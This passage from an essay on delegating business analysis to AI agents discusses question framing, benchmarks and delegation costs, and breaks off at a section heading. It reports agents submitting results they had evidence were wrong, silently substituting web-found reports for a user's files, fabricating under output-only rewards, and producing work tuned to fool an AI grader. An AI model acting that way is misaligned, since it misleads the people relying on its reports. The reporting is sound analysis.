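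An agent can recognise a problem and still submit an answer without reporting it. Trinh and colleagues examined 20 failures on database tasks in which Claude Opus 4.6 had pursued the wrong goal or invented something, although it could have asked for help. In 8 of them, it had clear evidence that its result was wrong and submitted it anyway. In one typical case, it reasoned that the task was impossible and then submitted an empty result. Twenty cases are too few to reliably estimate how often this happens.

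An agent may also replace material that it can't use. In one task that Wang and colleagues recorded, a user supplied annual reports from several companies as PDF files. The agent had trouble reading the numbers in them, so it searched the web for the companies' reports and used those instead. This may have done no harm, because the reports were public. If the files had contained a company's private sales data, a web search could at best have found figures about something else.

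Most agents in that study reached the end of their tasks, but their success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the professionals'. A completed report was therefore weak evidence that the agent had been able to do what it was asked to do.

### What training and benchmarks reward

In each of these failures, the agent carries on when it would do better to stop, ask or object. One explanation is that training and benchmarks use complete briefs and reward finished answers. Suppose a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. An agent with a 20% chance of correctly guessing a missing definition earns 0.2 points on average if it guesses, and nothing if it reports that the definition is missing. Under this rule, any chance of being right makes guessing the better choice. If the benchmark instead deducted one point for a wrong answer, guessing would be better only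 when the chance of being right exceeded 50%.

Most benchmarks also give the agent a complete brief and nobody to ask. As Trinh and colleagues point out, an agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly then gets the same score as it would have for asking. Developers who use these scores to choose between versions of a model cannot tell which version would have asked.

This arithmetic shows what the scoring favours, but not how any particular model acquired its habits. The best experimental evidence comes from the same researchers, who used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, an open model much smaller than the leading ones. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a higher score. The agent gained 0.3 points for a question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task, it also received up to one point, in proportion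 to the share of blockers it had found.

The researchers trained the model on 120 tasks and tested it on 30 others, separately for databases and programming. In both domains its questions became more relevant and it found more of the gaps. It also solved more tasks, although it was not rewarded for correct final answers. Training in either domain alone also improved its questions in the other, but by less.

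The experiment shows that a different reward can change how one small model asks for help in two kinds of technical work. It does not prove that the usual rewards caused the problem, because training can correct a habit that has another cause. The experiment also depended on a list of every planted gap, which nobody has for an ordinary business analysis.

Other explanations are inferred from models' behaviour. Wang and colleagues suggest that training that rewards a model just for producing an output may reinforce fabrication. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* proposes that models may treat agreement as the goal when a user seems to want confirmation. On BullshitBench, extended reasoning made several families of models worse at rejecting nonsense. Arena suggests this may be because reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive, so they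 put the extra effort into constructing an answer.

The differences between developers could be an effect of training. In Arena's results, Qwen 3.5 rejected 78% of the nonsense questions and DeepSeek V3.2, a larger model, rejected only 13%, so size alone doesn't explain the gap. But the two models differ in many ways besides what their training rewarded. A direct test would train two copies of the same model, reward only one for finishing the task whether or not the brief makes sense, and compare how often each objects.

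The software around a model also affects when the model gives up. In one research task from Lu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 scored 0.4 out of 1 in OpenAI's Codex and zero in Claude Code. They attribute the difference to Codex's built-in instructions, which encourage the model to keep using its tools. Persistence helped there because the information was available to find. The same instructions could do harm in a purchasing problem with no solution, where the agent ought to stop.

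## Whether agents can recognise the right question themselves

The failures described so far suggest that an analysis is useful only if it answers the right question, and that agents lack the strategic recognition to tell which question that is. Both claims are partly true, but it doesn't follow that nobody should trust agents with analysis.

### The premise the argument leaves out

The claim that useful analysis needs the right question is nearly true by definition, though parts of a badly framed report can be worth keeping. In the subscription company, the comparison of discounts would still help whoever decides what to offer the customers who left deliberately. But the claim doesn't require the analyst to have found the question. If the manager already has the right question, an agent with no strategic recognition can return a useful report.

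The claim that agents cannot recognise a poor question is too strong if it means that they never do, because some models rejected most of the nonsensical questions on BullshitBench. If it means that they do so too seldom to be relied on alone, it is also true of many people. Kimball's busy statistician answered the wrong question, and officials chose the questions in the two government reviews.

The argument's conclusion also depends on nobody else noticing the wrong question. Suppose that 20 of every 100 briefs ask a question that doesn't serve the decision. If an agent notices 30% of these and tells the manager, 14 remain. A reviewer who catches half of those would let 7 reach the decision owner. A human analyst who notices 60% would leave 8, and the same reviewer would reduce these to 4. Without a reviewer, the human analyst would let through 8 wrong questions, slightly more than the 7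 that get past an agent with a reviewer.

These figures are invented, and they assume that the reviewer is as good at catching what the agent missed as what the analyst missed. A reviewer who wrote the brief may have the same misunderstanding that made it wrong, and so catch far fewer errors. Whatever the figures, whether to trust an agent depends on how often the brief is wrong, how well the reviewer catches errors, and the agent's own ability. The evidence on that ability comes from theories of business strategy and from tests of AI systems in scientific research.

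### Good predictions about a narrow set of options

*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a paper accepted for the journal Strategy Science's special issue "Can AI Do Strategy?", presents a mathematical model of a market in which every firm lets an AI agent choose its business model. A business model here means the firm's activities and the resources they require. Each agent works within an "awareness frame", which consists of a list of business models it can propose, a list of results it can record, and a set of theories that predict results from business models. The lists must be finite but may have trillions of entries.

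In each period, the agent predicts what each option would bring over a limited number of future periods and chooses the one that looks most valuable. It then observes the result and adjusts how much weight it gives to each theory. It sees results only for the business models it has chosen.

Suppose an agent expects a profit of 10 from selling subscriptions and 8 from selling single copies, though single copies would really earn 15. It chooses subscriptions and earns 10, exactly as it predicted. It never tests its estimate for single copies, so it has no reason to change it. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. Each firm makes the best choice given its predictions, and the predictions are right about everything that actually happens. The paper proves that the agents' market gets arbitrarily close to such a state in finite time. The agents experiment before then, and may introduce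 business models that no firm has tried, but they stop once further experiments no longer seem worthwhile.

A manager who checked the agent's forecasts against results would find almost no errors. The market can produce a kind of result missing from the agent's list, which starts a new round of learning, but the paper proves that the market then settles again. A person can also restart the search deliberately by adding a business model or a new kind of result to the agent's lists. In the paper's example, marketing managers discover that customers mean different things by "high quality". They add customer segments to the company's data, and the agent can then evaluate a product for one segment, which it could not represent before. The subscription company might need a similar addition. If its system records every lost customer as "cancelled", no analysis of that column will separate failed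 payments from deliberate departures.

Managers may rationally choose not to make such a change. In the model, they leave the agent alone when profits are high enough that another round of experiments looks like an unnecessary risk.

The proof concerns agents that can't add business models to their own lists. The paper assumes rather than proves that people can sense when an entry is missing and agents can't, and it leaves open whether this difference will last. All the machine-learning research it cites for the difference dates from 2024 or earlier, before the models behind today's agents. It also acknowledges that firms run entirely by people fall into the same trap, because managers too learn only from what they have tried. A workflow agent is less confined than the agents in the model. With access to the payment records, it could create a category for failed payments itself if it thought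 to check them.

### The pull of the usual answer

*Mean Articulation Machines*, from the same special issue, gives a reason an agent might not think to look. A language model learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous body of text, and the most frequent patterns influence it most. It writes by choosing among the most likely continuations, so unusual ideas rarely appear even when they would make sense. According to the paper, this makes models excellent at expressing the typical view of a subject. They do well on tasks that depend on established knowledge, such as applying a familiar strategy framework, and badly on tasks that require a strategy no one has yet described.

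Felin and Holweg's *Theory Is All You Need* (2024) belongs to a related school, which holds that companies find new strategies by forming theories about causes. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* cites it for the point that language models are built to make plausible predictions rather than causal explanations, and so can't replace a theory that recasts the problem. In the subscription case, a discount is a plausible reply to almost any question about cancellations, but to recast the problem, someone has to ask what causes the losses.

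However, a manager has often overlooked the usual answer. Failed card payments are a familiar problem for subscription businesses, and an agent that repeated the standard advice on losing customers might well mention them. A bias towards common ideas does the most harm when the decision depends on something specific to the company.

A language model has already made a breakthrough in mathematics, contrary to the further claim in *Mean Articulation Machines* that the architecture of these models rules out scientific breakthroughs. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, the study of arrangements of points, lines and shapes. The result is strong evidence that a model can answer a hard question. But mathematicians had posed the conjecture, and anyone with the training can check the argument, so it is much weaker evidence that a model can tell which question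 someone needs answered.

Mowshowitz (2026), an AI commentator, wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. He also found it very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. He relied on impressions and user feedback, so he gives no failure rate, but his account suggests that the problem hasn't disappeared as models have become more capable.

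### What the case for agents establishes

The title of Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, suggests a case for the other side, but the paper's result concerns authority. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, starts from a theory by van den Steen that defines strategy as "the smallest set of choices to optimally guide other choices". In the model, a project consists of several decisions, each made by a different manager. A decision earns revenue if it suits the outside world, and more if it fits with the other decisions:

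revenue from a decision = value of suiting the outside world + value of fitting with each other decision

Suppose a product design earns 5 if customers like it and another 3 if the factory can produce it efficiently. The managers and the strategist may disagree about the best choice even when they have the same information. The strategist can then persuade the managers or use formal control over their decisions. Control adds the most value when persuasion is least effective, which is when agreement is low and the strategist and managers differ greatly in confidence.

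Gans assumes that an AI strategist is better than a person where data are plentiful and worse in new or ambiguous situations. In data-rich fields, managers will tend to agree with the AI anyway, so it needs less formal authority where its analysis is strongest. The paper, which Gans calls a thought experiment, assumes the AI's advantage and fixes the list of decisions from the start, so it can't show whether an AI would recognise that the company is working on the wrong decision.

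Other researchers, including Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), have tested how well language models generate and judge business strategies. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* summarises this work as showing that performance depends on the setting, the evaluation method and how people and machines divide the work. A good result in one test is therefore a weak guide to how an agent would perform in another company.

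Scientific research offers more direct evidence, because choosing questions is part of a scientist's job. *TastyBench*, a project to measure "research taste", distinguishes strategic taste (choosing a problem) from tactical taste (choosing how to study it), and an agent could have one without the other.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared research proposals written by six models with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models received a snapshot of the research literature that ended in 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four fields. They proposed the tasks and methods that researchers went on to use, but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest below them on expected success.

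In this test, the models were better at finding a direction than at planning the work, the opposite of what the argument against trust implies. But the benchmark rewards proposals for resembling what people did next, so if a whole field pursued a poor question, a model with a better one would lose points. The experts' ratings give little support to the idea that models lost points this way, since the AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper were rated lowest.

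A scientific field's direction is also easier to find than a company's, because the models in *IdeaTaste* could draw on thousands of published papers that indicate what the field considers important, while a manager's priorities may not be written down anywhere.

### Ninety-two pairs of research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can tell better AI safety research proposals from worse ones. Nobody can calculate a proposal's value in advance, so the study measured how often a model's preference matched an experienced researcher's.

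Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers rated each set, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig's team kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

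Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, matching the researchers' preferences in 60% of pairs. Kimi K3 scored 59%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would match the preferences 77% of the time. General ability did not predict the ranking well. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, scored 56%, while the much newer Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%.

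With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses every time will score between about 40% and 60% in 95 out of 100 tests. Nearly all the models were in that range. If all 19 had been guessing independently, the chance that at least one would reach 60% would be about 40% to 50%. But Fable 5's result is probably more than luck, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and from 46% to 58% in a version where it scored one proposal at a time.

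The human figure is uncertain too. In 74 of the pairs, the two proposals answered different questions, and often no second researcher had rated both. In those cases, Baig and colleagues compared scores from two different researchers, one for each proposal. They also had to decide which pairs to drop when a proposal appeared too often, and other choices would have put the human figure anywhere from 70% to 82%. One researcher supplied about 40% of the preferences that the models had to match, so the test measures, to a considerable extent, whether a model shares that person's taste.

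Before any discussion or selection, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. The 77% figure is their agreement rate on clear cases. Even on those, the people and the models worked under different conditions, because the people could discuss the proposals and the models could not. For each batch of 15 proposals, the researchers had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in pairs, or ten minutes per proposal. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither side had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

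The recorded discussions partly show what the researchers disagreed about. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal. In 23%, they had different expectations about facts, such as how widely a technique would work. In another 21%, they weighted importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. An experiment could settle a disagreement about facts, but a disagreement about weights has no correct answer for a model to find. In a company, the decision owner can settle it by telling the agent what matters most.

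One finding closely resembles the failures of workflow agents that keep to the wording of a brief when they should consider its purpose. The instructions told both the researchers and the models not to judge how well a proposal answered its question, since all the proposals did that well enough. But when two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations still relied on how well each one answered it, compared with 5% for other pairs. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 pairs, so the gain amounts to about three more correct choices.

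### Agents with a goal that people have defined

Agents did far better in another study from August 2026, in which people had chosen the goal and a way to measure it. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner started from ten known faults in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), and selected three to five tests to measure each one. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model, looked at the score and proposed another.

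The score for each test is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

For example, a method that raises a model from 40% to 70% closes half of the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. Because a geometric mean multiplies the shares together, a method that improved two tests and left a third unchanged would score zero.

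The agents reduced all ten faults, and the best-scoring methods also worked on tests that the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair comparison. The 28 researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts and therefore included some luck.

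The researchers also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no clear difference, so the agents did not need a person to suggest a direction within the goal they had been given.

People set the goal, and their choice mattered a great deal. When agents worked on a single test for a fault instead of several, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. An agent can raise its score on a poor measure without fixing the fault, just as the subscription company's agent can find the best discount without stopping most of the losses. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

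The two studies suggest that agents are good at solving problems and bad at choosing them, but some of the difference may come from feedback. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study received a score after every attempt, whereas the models in TASTE gave a verdict without learning whether it was right. A manager's analysis usually resembles TASTE in this respect, because nobody can score the question until after the decision, if ever.

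### Missing ability or missing context

Agents may choose poor questions because they don't know what people in the company know. However intelligent an agent is, it can't know that another team is already repairing the card payments if that isn't in any file, and neither could a consultant on the first day of a project. A company can supply missing context by writing it down, but if agents can't recognise the right question even with that context, a person has to choose it.

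TASTE offers some evidence, since Baig and colleagues varied what they told the models about the researchers' standards. The models received no guidance, the researchers' scoring instructions, examples of the researchers' ratings and comments, or both the instructions and the examples.

| Model | No guidance | Instructions | Examples | Instructions and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |
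| Claude Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |

The instructions helped every model, and helped Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 a lot, so part of the shortfall came from missing context. The examples had mixed effects. Kimi K3 reached 66% with them, above the best score in the main test, but Opus 5 did much worse. The models' explanations suggest this was because many relied on crude shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher tended to like, instead of drawing the right lesson from the information they had.

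*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) reports similar evidence from games in which models must infer something hidden, such as an opponent's card. The researchers trained a simple statistical tool to estimate the hidden fact from the numbers inside the model as it prepared its move, and also asked the model directly. In four of five comparisons, the tool's estimate was more accurate than the model's answer, so the model held information that it failed to report.

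The model also made poor use of what it had worked out. Playing the best move for the tool's estimates would have improved the result in about 95% of games. When Sobotka and colleagues wrote the estimates into the model's instructions, it didn't play consistently better. The main experiments used fairly small open models. The games also had fixed rules and payoffs, so they test how a model uses information, not how it chooses a question. But the results count against the idea that an agent will act well as soon as it has the facts.

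The two explanations also overlap, because a good analyst who lacks context asks for it. An agent that doesn't ask lacks both the context and the ability to seek it. Training may improve this ability, as it did for the small model that Trinh and colleagues rewarded for asking relevant questions.

Researchers could separate the explanations by studying decisions that companies have already made, where the people involved can describe what they knew at the time and which question would have served them. In the first condition, agents and experienced analysts from outside the company would receive the same brief. In the second, new agents and analysts would also receive a file of what insiders knew, such as earlier attempts, work already under way and unwritten limits, but the file would not state the right question. In the third, the brief would come with an equally long file of irrelevant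 material instead, in case extra reading alone changes the results. In the fourth, participants would receive only the brief but could question a well-informed employee.

Some of the briefs should already ask the right question, so that an agent can't score well by objecting to everything. People who don't know whether an agent or an analyst wrote a report would judge whether it addressed the right question. To reliably detect a difference between 60% and 77%, the experiment would need about 110 cases in each group, if each participant worked on a different case.

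If the agents did badly with the brief alone but as well as the analysts with the file, the problem would be missing context. If the file helped the analysts much more than the agents, the problem would be that the agents couldn't use it well. And if the agents did well with the file but badly when they had to get the same facts by asking, they would be able to recognise the right question only after someone had thought to tell them what they needed to know.

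## Choosing which tasks to hand over

An agent can be useful even if someone else decides what question to answer. A company choosing which tasks to delegate therefore needs to know how well agents work once the question is settled, and which of its tasks have a settled question.

### Results on work with a settled question

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects, including videos, 3D models, floor plans and data dashboards. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the brief and the files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the professional's.

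In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects successfully. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% by the summer of 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra, so the choice of model makes a large difference.

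Part of the rise up to the summer came from more generous test conditions. In the first test, agents spent an average of $2.34 per project. In the later one, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours and $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. It also added a second agent that criticised each draft so that the first could revise it. A company that runs the same model on a small budget without a critic should expect worse results.

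These scores barely measure framing, because the researchers used only projects that were already well defined. The freelancer who had done each job supplied the brief and the files, and Mazeika and colleagues kept only projects in which these were sufficient. They left out work that requires talking to the client, and their instructions to the agents included "Do not ask any questions." One brief is for a dashboard of countries' happiness scores, and it specifies the map, the second chart and the only data file to use. An agent passes if it builds that dashboard well, and would probably fail if it noticed that the client needed something else and delivered that instead.

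Few of the projects resemble a business analysis, since the largest categories include video, 3D modelling and graphic design. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to office work, testing nine models on 160 bookkeeping tasks set in ten invented companies. A typical task is to reconcile two sets of records or work out which expenses belong in the current month. Accountants wrote roughly 14 requirements for each task.

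Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the requirements on average, but it met all of them in only 9.5% of its attempts. Each model tried every task eight times, and Fable 5 got 20.1% of the tasks entirely right at least once and 1.9% entirely right all eight times. A manager who tries an agent on one month's accounts and finds no errors has therefore learned little about how it will do next month.

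The scores are low partly because the researchers wanted a hard test. Leading models did well on the original pool of 599 tasks, so the researchers kept the companies whose tasks were hardest for the models. Newer models, including Fable 5.2, have also come out since.

Benchek and colleagues used a language model to classify 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models. It classified 53 as faulty reasoning, 10 as missing information, 8 as misread instructions, 3 as poor planning and none as misuse of a tool. Typically the agent found the right documents, and often the right intermediate figures, but then applied the wrong rule. In one case Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. These are mostly execution errors, and an accountant who knows the rules can find them. The benchmark doesn't test whether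 an agent would stop and ask, because the researchers removed 24 tasks in which the right response was to decline or request clarification.

Models did well much earlier on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of shorter tasks from many professions. In October 2025, when no agent could complete more than 2.5% of the freelance projects, Mazeika and colleagues already described models as near human parity on GDPval's kind of work, such as writing, web research and administration. Scores from GDPval's automatic grader call for some caution because the grader agrees with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agree with one another.

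The same generation of models looked nearly as good as professionals on one set of tasks and almost useless on another. The length of a task doesn't explain the difference. On the freelance projects tested in 2026, agents' success rates were no lower for projects that had taken professionals longer. The agents could finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled musician can do quickly.

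A particular employer's work can be harder still, so a company has to judge its own tasks one by one. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where she works, and no model met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### Five questions about a task

**Is the question settled?** A question is settled when the decision owner has good reason to think its answer will help them make the decision. "Which invoices match an order?" is settled because finance staff need the answer to decide which to pay. "Which discount would best reduce cancellations?" is just as precise, but it's settled only if someone has found out why customers leave.

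*Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* (Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting manufacturing tasks in a similar way, by whether they are routine, how severe the consequences are, how clear the goal is and how many solutions are possible. It suggests leaving paint inspection on car parts to an AI system because the task is routine, the answer is either "accept" or "reject", and a mistake does limited harm. A person would check the system's decisions when a new kind of part arrives.

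Their other example is choosing a location for a new factory. They describe the goal as clear and measurable, and would let an AI system screen locations while people keep a share of the decision. A clear goal makes it easier to compare locations, but asking where to build assumes that the company should build at all, when it might do better to expand an old plant or pay another manufacturer.

**Can someone check the answer without redoing the work?** *AI Agent Delegation Is a Checking Problem, Not a Capability Problem* (Bradshaw, 2026) compares two hypothetical tasks. In one, an agent checks a supplier's price list against a contract and lists the prices that have changed. A reviewer can count the rows, compare the totals with the previous list and look up the clause behind each change. In the other, the agent summarises a quarter's customer feedback. To check whether the summary is faithful,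 the reviewer has to read the feedback, which is the work the company wanted to avoid.

**Is the necessary context written down?** An agent can use a contract in a shared folder, but not a promise that a sales director made over lunch. According to Marx and colleagues, companies mostly record what happened and how to carry out procedures, and neglect definitions and rules about what is allowed. An agent may therefore have ten years of sales figures but no definition of an "active customer". One test is whether a competent stranger could do the task using only the folder. If not, someone has to write down what is missing or do the task themselves.

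**Can the company reverse the decision?** A discount is easier to reverse than a factory closure. The answer also depends on what the agent is allowed to do with its result. In *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, Holmström (2026) gives the example of customers asking about the status of an invoice. An agent might draft a reply for an employee to send, send standard replies itself when the records match, or send the reply and close the case. Only the first option lets an employee delete a bad reply before the customer reads it. Holmström argues that each extension of an agent's authority needs its own approval, based on evidence from that workflow.

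**How much harm would a wrong answer do?** The harm includes whatever happens before anyone notices the mistake. A wrong figure in an internal chart may cause an awkward meeting, but the same figure in a price list could affect every order for a month. If the harm would be trivial, the answers to the other questions don't matter much. For example, a manager can safely ask an agent for 20 possible names for a staff newsletter.

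The order matters because a good answer to a later question can hide a bad answer to an earlier one. If a manager first asks whether the result is easy to check, the discount comparison looks ideal for an agent.

### Eight common tasks

The answers below are judgements about a typical company, and a particular company may have good reason to change them.

| Task | Question settled? | Easy to check? | Context written down? | Reversible? | Cost of a wrong answer | What to hand over |
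|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching invoices to orders | Yes | Yes, by order number and amount | Yes | Until payment | Low per invoice | Everything except approving payments |
| Extracting renewal dates from contracts | Yes | Yes, against the page cited | Yes | Until a deadline passes | Low to moderate | Everything, with a check of a sample |
| Producing the monthly sales report | Usually | Yes, by recalculating totals | Mostly | Yes | Low | Everything, once the definitions are fixed |
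| Summarising customer feedback | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Moderate | A draft that links each point to comments |
| Forecasting demand for stock | Usually | Partly, against past sales | Often not planned promotions | Partly | Moderate | The forecast, after a manager lists upcoming changes |
| Comparing discounts to keep customers | Only if the causes of losses are known | The sums, but not the premise | Partly | Yes | Moderate to high | The comparison, after someone establishes the causes |
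| Diagnosing falling sales | No | No | Seldom | Depends on the remedy | High | Gathering data and listing possible causes |
| Entering a new market | No | No | Partly | Hardly | Very high | Research on narrower questions that managers choose |

An agent can still do much of the work in the last two rows. To diagnose falling sales, a manager could ask it whether the fall is in one region or all of them, whether customers buy less often or spend less each time, and when the change began. Each question has a definite answer that an analyst can check against the sales records.

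A manager who divides a task this way is still responsible for choosing the questions. If none of the narrower questions is about competitors, the agent could answer them all correctly and the company would still not learn that a rival had opened nearby. Answering the narrower questions well is also weak evidence that the agent can explain the whole problem. Holmström warns that because neighbouring steps in a workflow share data and vocabulary, people easily assume that a system that does one step well can do the next.

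The review of veterans' contracts combined two tasks that belong in different parts of the table. Extracting a contract's value is like extracting renewal dates, but deciding which contracts the department could do without is more like diagnosing falling sales.

### When the saving covers the risk

A manager can estimate whether delegation pays by comparing the money it saves with the extra losses it causes. In this invented example, an analyst charges $4,000 for an analysis and an agent costs $550, both including a person's review, so delegating saves $3,450. The company loses $200,000 if it acts on an analysis with the wrong frame.

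The average loss per task is:

expected loss = share of tasks misframed × (1 − catch rate) × cost of acting on a wrong frame

If the agent misframes 5% of tasks and the review catches half of those, the expected loss from wrong decisions is 0.05 × 0.5 × $200,000, or $5,000 per task. That is more than the $3,450 the company saves on the work, so delegation looks like a bad deal.

But this calculation assumes that the analyst never misframes a task. If the analyst misframes 2% of tasks and the same review catches half of those errors, the analyst's work has an expected loss of $2,000 per task. Delegation then adds only $3,000 to the expected loss, and the company gains $450 per task.

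The formula also gives the catch rate at which delegation starts to pay. Against an analyst who never misframes, the expected loss from the agent has to be smaller than the saving:

0.05 × (1 − catch rate) × $200,000 < $3,450

Dividing both sides by $10,000 shows that the review must miss fewer than 34.5% of the agent's framing failures, which means catching more than 65.5% of them. When the agent is compared with the analyst who misframes 2% of tasks, the review must catch more than 42.5%.

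The requirement changes greatly with the stakes. With the other figures unchanged, the review would have to catch at least these shares:

| Cost of acting on a wrong frame | Analyst never misframes | Analyst misframes 2% |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | No catch needed | No catch needed |
| $200,000 | 65.5% | 42.5% |
| $2,000,000 | 96.6% | 94.3% |

Delegating an analysis is worthwhile when a mistake would cost $20,000, even if the review never catches a framing failure. But when a mistake would cost $2 million, the review has to be almost perfect, and saving a few thousand dollars on the analysis is a poor reason to take the risk.

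The $450 advantage is fragile. If the agent misframed 6% of tasks, delegation would lose $550 per task, and a company would need data from thousands of tasks to tell a 5% rate from a 6% rate. The result also assumes that the reviewer catches the same share of framing failures from the analyst and the agent. If the reviewer catches half of the analyst's but only 30% of the agent's, perhaps because the analyst mentions doubts in conversation, the agent's expected loss rises to $7,000 and delegation loses $1,550 per task. Few companies know either catch rate, since measuring one takes deliberate effort.

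The sorting questions help because the share of misframed tasks depends partly on which tasks the manager delegates. If the manager delegates only tasks whose question is already settled and the share falls to 1%, the expected loss is $1,000, and delegation saves money even compared with using the perfect analyst.

The company could also spend part of the saving on a better review. If an extra $1,000 raised the catch rate from 50% to 80%, the expected loss at the original 5% error rate would fall from $5,000 to $2,000. The agent, the better review and the expected loss would then total $3,550, still less than the perfect analyst's $4,000.

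An average is most useful for decisions a company makes often. A company that enters one new market in a decade can't offset a bad decision with savings from many similar ones, so it should also ask whether it could survive the loss. The calculation also leaves out execution errors and fabrications, which would add to the losses on both sides.

### Why ease of checking isn't enough

Bradshaw argues that whether a task is worth delegating depends on how easily someone can check the result, not on how capable the agent is. Agents can now attempt so many tasks that asking whether they can do one usually gets a yes, and a successful trial with tidy data is weak evidence that the fourth run will work with different data. It's more useful to ask how anyone would find out that a result is wrong, how long that would take and what the error would affect in the meantime.

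The argument has some support. The companies in the Australian study mostly used agents internally for work they could check, and checking can be far quicker than doing the work. Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index took an average of 11.4 minutes to judge projects that had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours. But the evaluators could compare each project with a professional's finished version, which people checking an agent's work in an office don't have. Many of the early agents' faults were also obvious, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluation to take longer as the work improves.

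Capability still matters, because someone has to redo or repair the work that fails the check. Suppose, with the same invented prices, that the reviewer spots every bad result and the company then pays the analyst to start over. If the agent succeeds 41.3% of the time, as Fable 5.2 did on the freelance projects, the average cost is $550 + 0.587 × $4,000, or about $2,900. If it succeeds 9.5% of the time, as Fable 5 did when the accounting benchmark required a fully correct answer, the average cost is $4,170, which is more than the $4,000 the company would have paid to use the analyst from the start. Repairing a partly correct result may cost less than starting again, but the saving depends on how much the agent got right.

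A check may take little effort because it misses things. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the freelance projects and adjusted it to agree with people's overall verdicts on earlier models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, and a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it. To notice the mismatch, a reviewer has to open the 3D file in the right program.

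Matching totals can mislead as well. In a practice task from Benchek and colleagues, a law firm wants to know whether it has correctly recorded the costs it pays on behalf of clients. Muse Spark 1.1 found that the ledger and the accounts both showed a balance of zero, and concluded that the accounts needed no adjustment. But the firm had recorded $23,500 in fees for outside lawyers as ordinary expenses, so the fees never reached the account the model was checking. A reviewer who only confirmed that the balances matched would have agreed with the model.

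More careful checking would find those errors, but it wouldn't necessarily show whether the discount report, or the list of price changes in Bradshaw's example, answers the right question. Every changed price in Bradshaw's list may point to the right clause, and every total may match. But if the company is deciding whether to keep the supplier, and half of the deliveries arrive late, even a perfect list will be little help.

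Bradshaw could reply that a result isn't good unless it serves its purpose, so a proper check has to cover the question too. He does worry about output that is wrong in ways only someone with years in the job would notice. His rule is much more defensible if "check" has this broader meaning, but it no longer favours the tasks that look easiest. A clerk can verify a price list, but to decide whether it is what the company needs, the reviewer has to know about the late deliveries and the decision the managers are about to make.

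## Writing the brief and deciding when the agent must ask

The brief is the place to state which decision the agent's work is for. The agent needs this information even earlier than a reviewer does, because the agent chooses what to analyse.

### Seven lines that protect the frame

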